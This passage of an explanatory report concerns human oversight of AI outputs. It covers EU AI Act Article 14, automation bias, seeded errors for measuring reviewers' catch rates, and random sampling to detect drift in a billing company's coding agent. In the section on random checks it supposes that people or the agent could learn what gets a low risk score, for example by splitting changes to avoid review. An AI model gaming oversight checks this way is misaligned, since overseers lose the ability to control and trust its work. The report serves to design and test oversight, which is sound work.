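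In contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives weak evidence for checking every drug rather than only high-risk ones. Among units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs, 71% reported frequent errors, compared with 27% of units that checked every drug. But only 38% of units with no second check reported frequent errors, and it is hard to see why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or units that target their checks may be better at noticing and reporting errors. The survey didn't adjust for such differences.

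If the billing company wants two engineers to approve every database migration, the second should record a verdict before seeing the first's, and preferably before reading the AI agent's explanation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, will not be allowed to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

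For other high-risk systems, Article 14 is much less strict. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require a person to check every output of every high-risk system, so an organisation could probably comply with a selective checking rule if it can show that the rule suits the risk.

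These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

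Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that it does not mention the opposite fault, over-correction, which leads to under-reliance. A provider could therefore find it safest to design a system that encourages people to reject too many of its outputs. Those mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, such as a job applicant who was rejected after the AI had rightly recommended them. Laux and Ruschemeier think the omission may reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate some human error so that people stay in control.

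*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes a safeguard proposed by the European Parliament, under which people should not interfere with a system if this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". The final article leaves this out. An organisation that tested only for the bias named in the Act would count the errors its overseers missed but not the good outputs they rejected.

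### Measuring what overseers catch

Compliance with a checking rule is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the rule works. The nurses' 93.5% compliance rate would have satisfied most auditors. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest also measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, how results change over the long term, and how different oversight designs compare.

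Real errors are usually too rare to give a reliable estimate of the share that checking catches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 20 defects among 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one of them would lower the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

Seeded errors solve this problem. A seeded error is a known error that somebody places among real outputs to see whether overseers catch it. If the overseers' true catch rate is h and the test contains n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate is about

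1.96 · √(h(1 − h)/n)

The margin of error is widest when the catch rate, h, is 50%. With 96 seeded errors, it is 10 percentage points at that rate and about 9 at a catch rate of 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors, or about 384. To match the precision of 96 seeded errors using real ones, a team whose agent gets 2% of changes wrong would have to go through about 4,800 changes and know about every error in them.

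The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. The best source is the organisation's own past mistakes, including those that customers found. The test should also cover several types of error, because an average can hide a weakness in catching one of them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared a drug in a simulation with planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. Physicians were better at spotting allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A hospital might therefore learn from such a test who should check what.

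Too many seeded errors will distort the result. If the billing team adds four to every 200 changes, the error rate reviewers see doubles from 2% to 4%, and reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual. At that rate, a single reviewer would have to check 24 batches to see 96 seeded errors, so the team will probably have to combine results from several reviewers. It must also keep any seeded errors that reviewers approve out of the live system.

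To look for fatigue, the team can compare catch rates by hour of the day and by how many items the reviewer has already checked. The hour and the item count tend to rise together, so having reviewers start at different times helps separate their effects. The seeded errors should appear at random positions, and the team should compare the same people early and late, since careless reviewers may get through more items and so account for more of the late checks. With 96 seeded errors early and 96 late, the margin of error on the difference is up to 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in attention but not a slight one.

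Recording the time spent on each item takes almost no effort. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention, and approving a 400-line change after 15 seconds is certainly one. A long review is much weaker evidence of attention. The team can learn more from the times by comparing them with how many seeded errors reviewers caught. If reviews shorter than two minutes catch almost none, the team knows roughly how long a real check takes and can work out how many it has time for.

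None of this measures wrongful rejections. To measure them, the team needs to mix rejected items with approved ones and have somebody who doesn't know which are which review them again. Suppose reviewers rejected 130 of 1,000 changes, and a second review of 60 of those rejections finds that 44 were fine. Then about 95 of the 130 rejections were probably wrong. If about 950 of the 1,000 changes were correct, the wrongful rejection rate is about 10% (95 of 950).

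An organisation that wants to replace its checking rule can also copy MASAI's design. It can assign outputs at random to the old or new rule, seed both groups with the same kinds of errors, and compare catch rates, wrongful rejections and hours spent. Comparing this year's results with last year's is easier, but the agent will have changed in the meantime, so any difference may not be due to the rule.

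### What random checks can detect

The main objection to selective checking is that it depends on a risk score, and the score may stop working. The agent may start making mistakes in areas that used to be safe. People, or the agent, may also learn what gets a low score. For example, if small changes count as low-risk, a developer in a hurry can split a large change into five small ones to avoid a check.

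Random checks of the outputs that the score lets through are the best defence against this, because they don't depend on the score being right. If the team checks 300 of these outputs at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule from earlier, that their error rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the team finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

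An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 90 errors among 9,000 low-risk changes. If reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the changes they check, the limit rises to about 1.4%, which is another reason to measure the catch rate with seeded errors.

Regular random checks can detect drift if it is large enough. Suppose 1,000 low-risk changes go live each week without a human check, and the team checks a random 50 of them afterwards. At first 0.5% of all changes are wrong, but after an update 2% are. At the billing company's earlier prices, checking every change is worth the cost when 2% are wrong but not when 0.5% are, so the team needs to notice the increase.

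The team can't conclude much from one bad week, but it could investigate whenever it finds three or more errors in four weeks. If its checks catch every error in the sample, it will notice the increase in errors within the first full four weeks about 76% of the time. It will also have a false alarm in about 8% of the four-week periods when nothing has changed. If the checks catch only 70% of errors, the chance of noticing the increase falls to about 53%. The checks cost $2,000 a week, while the extra errors would cost about $75,000 a week. When the team already knows that the model or the risk score has changed, it should treat the system as new rather than wait for errors to appear in the sample.

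Random checks also discourage gaming if nobody can predict them, so the team should draw the sample after the work is finished. Someone who gets one bad change past the score has only a 5% chance of having it sampled, but someone who does so 20 times has about a 64% chance of having at least one sampled. The team should also sample whole tasks, because the five small changes may each look fine when only the combination is wrong.

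Random checks can't protect against a rare disaster. If one change in 10,000 would wipe out customer records, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one, and it would take about 30,000 random checks to be 95% sure of finding one. By then, several such changes would probably have gone live. The company needs to check every action that could do this kind of damage before it runs, whatever its risk score, and to keep such actions few enough that somebody can check each one properly.
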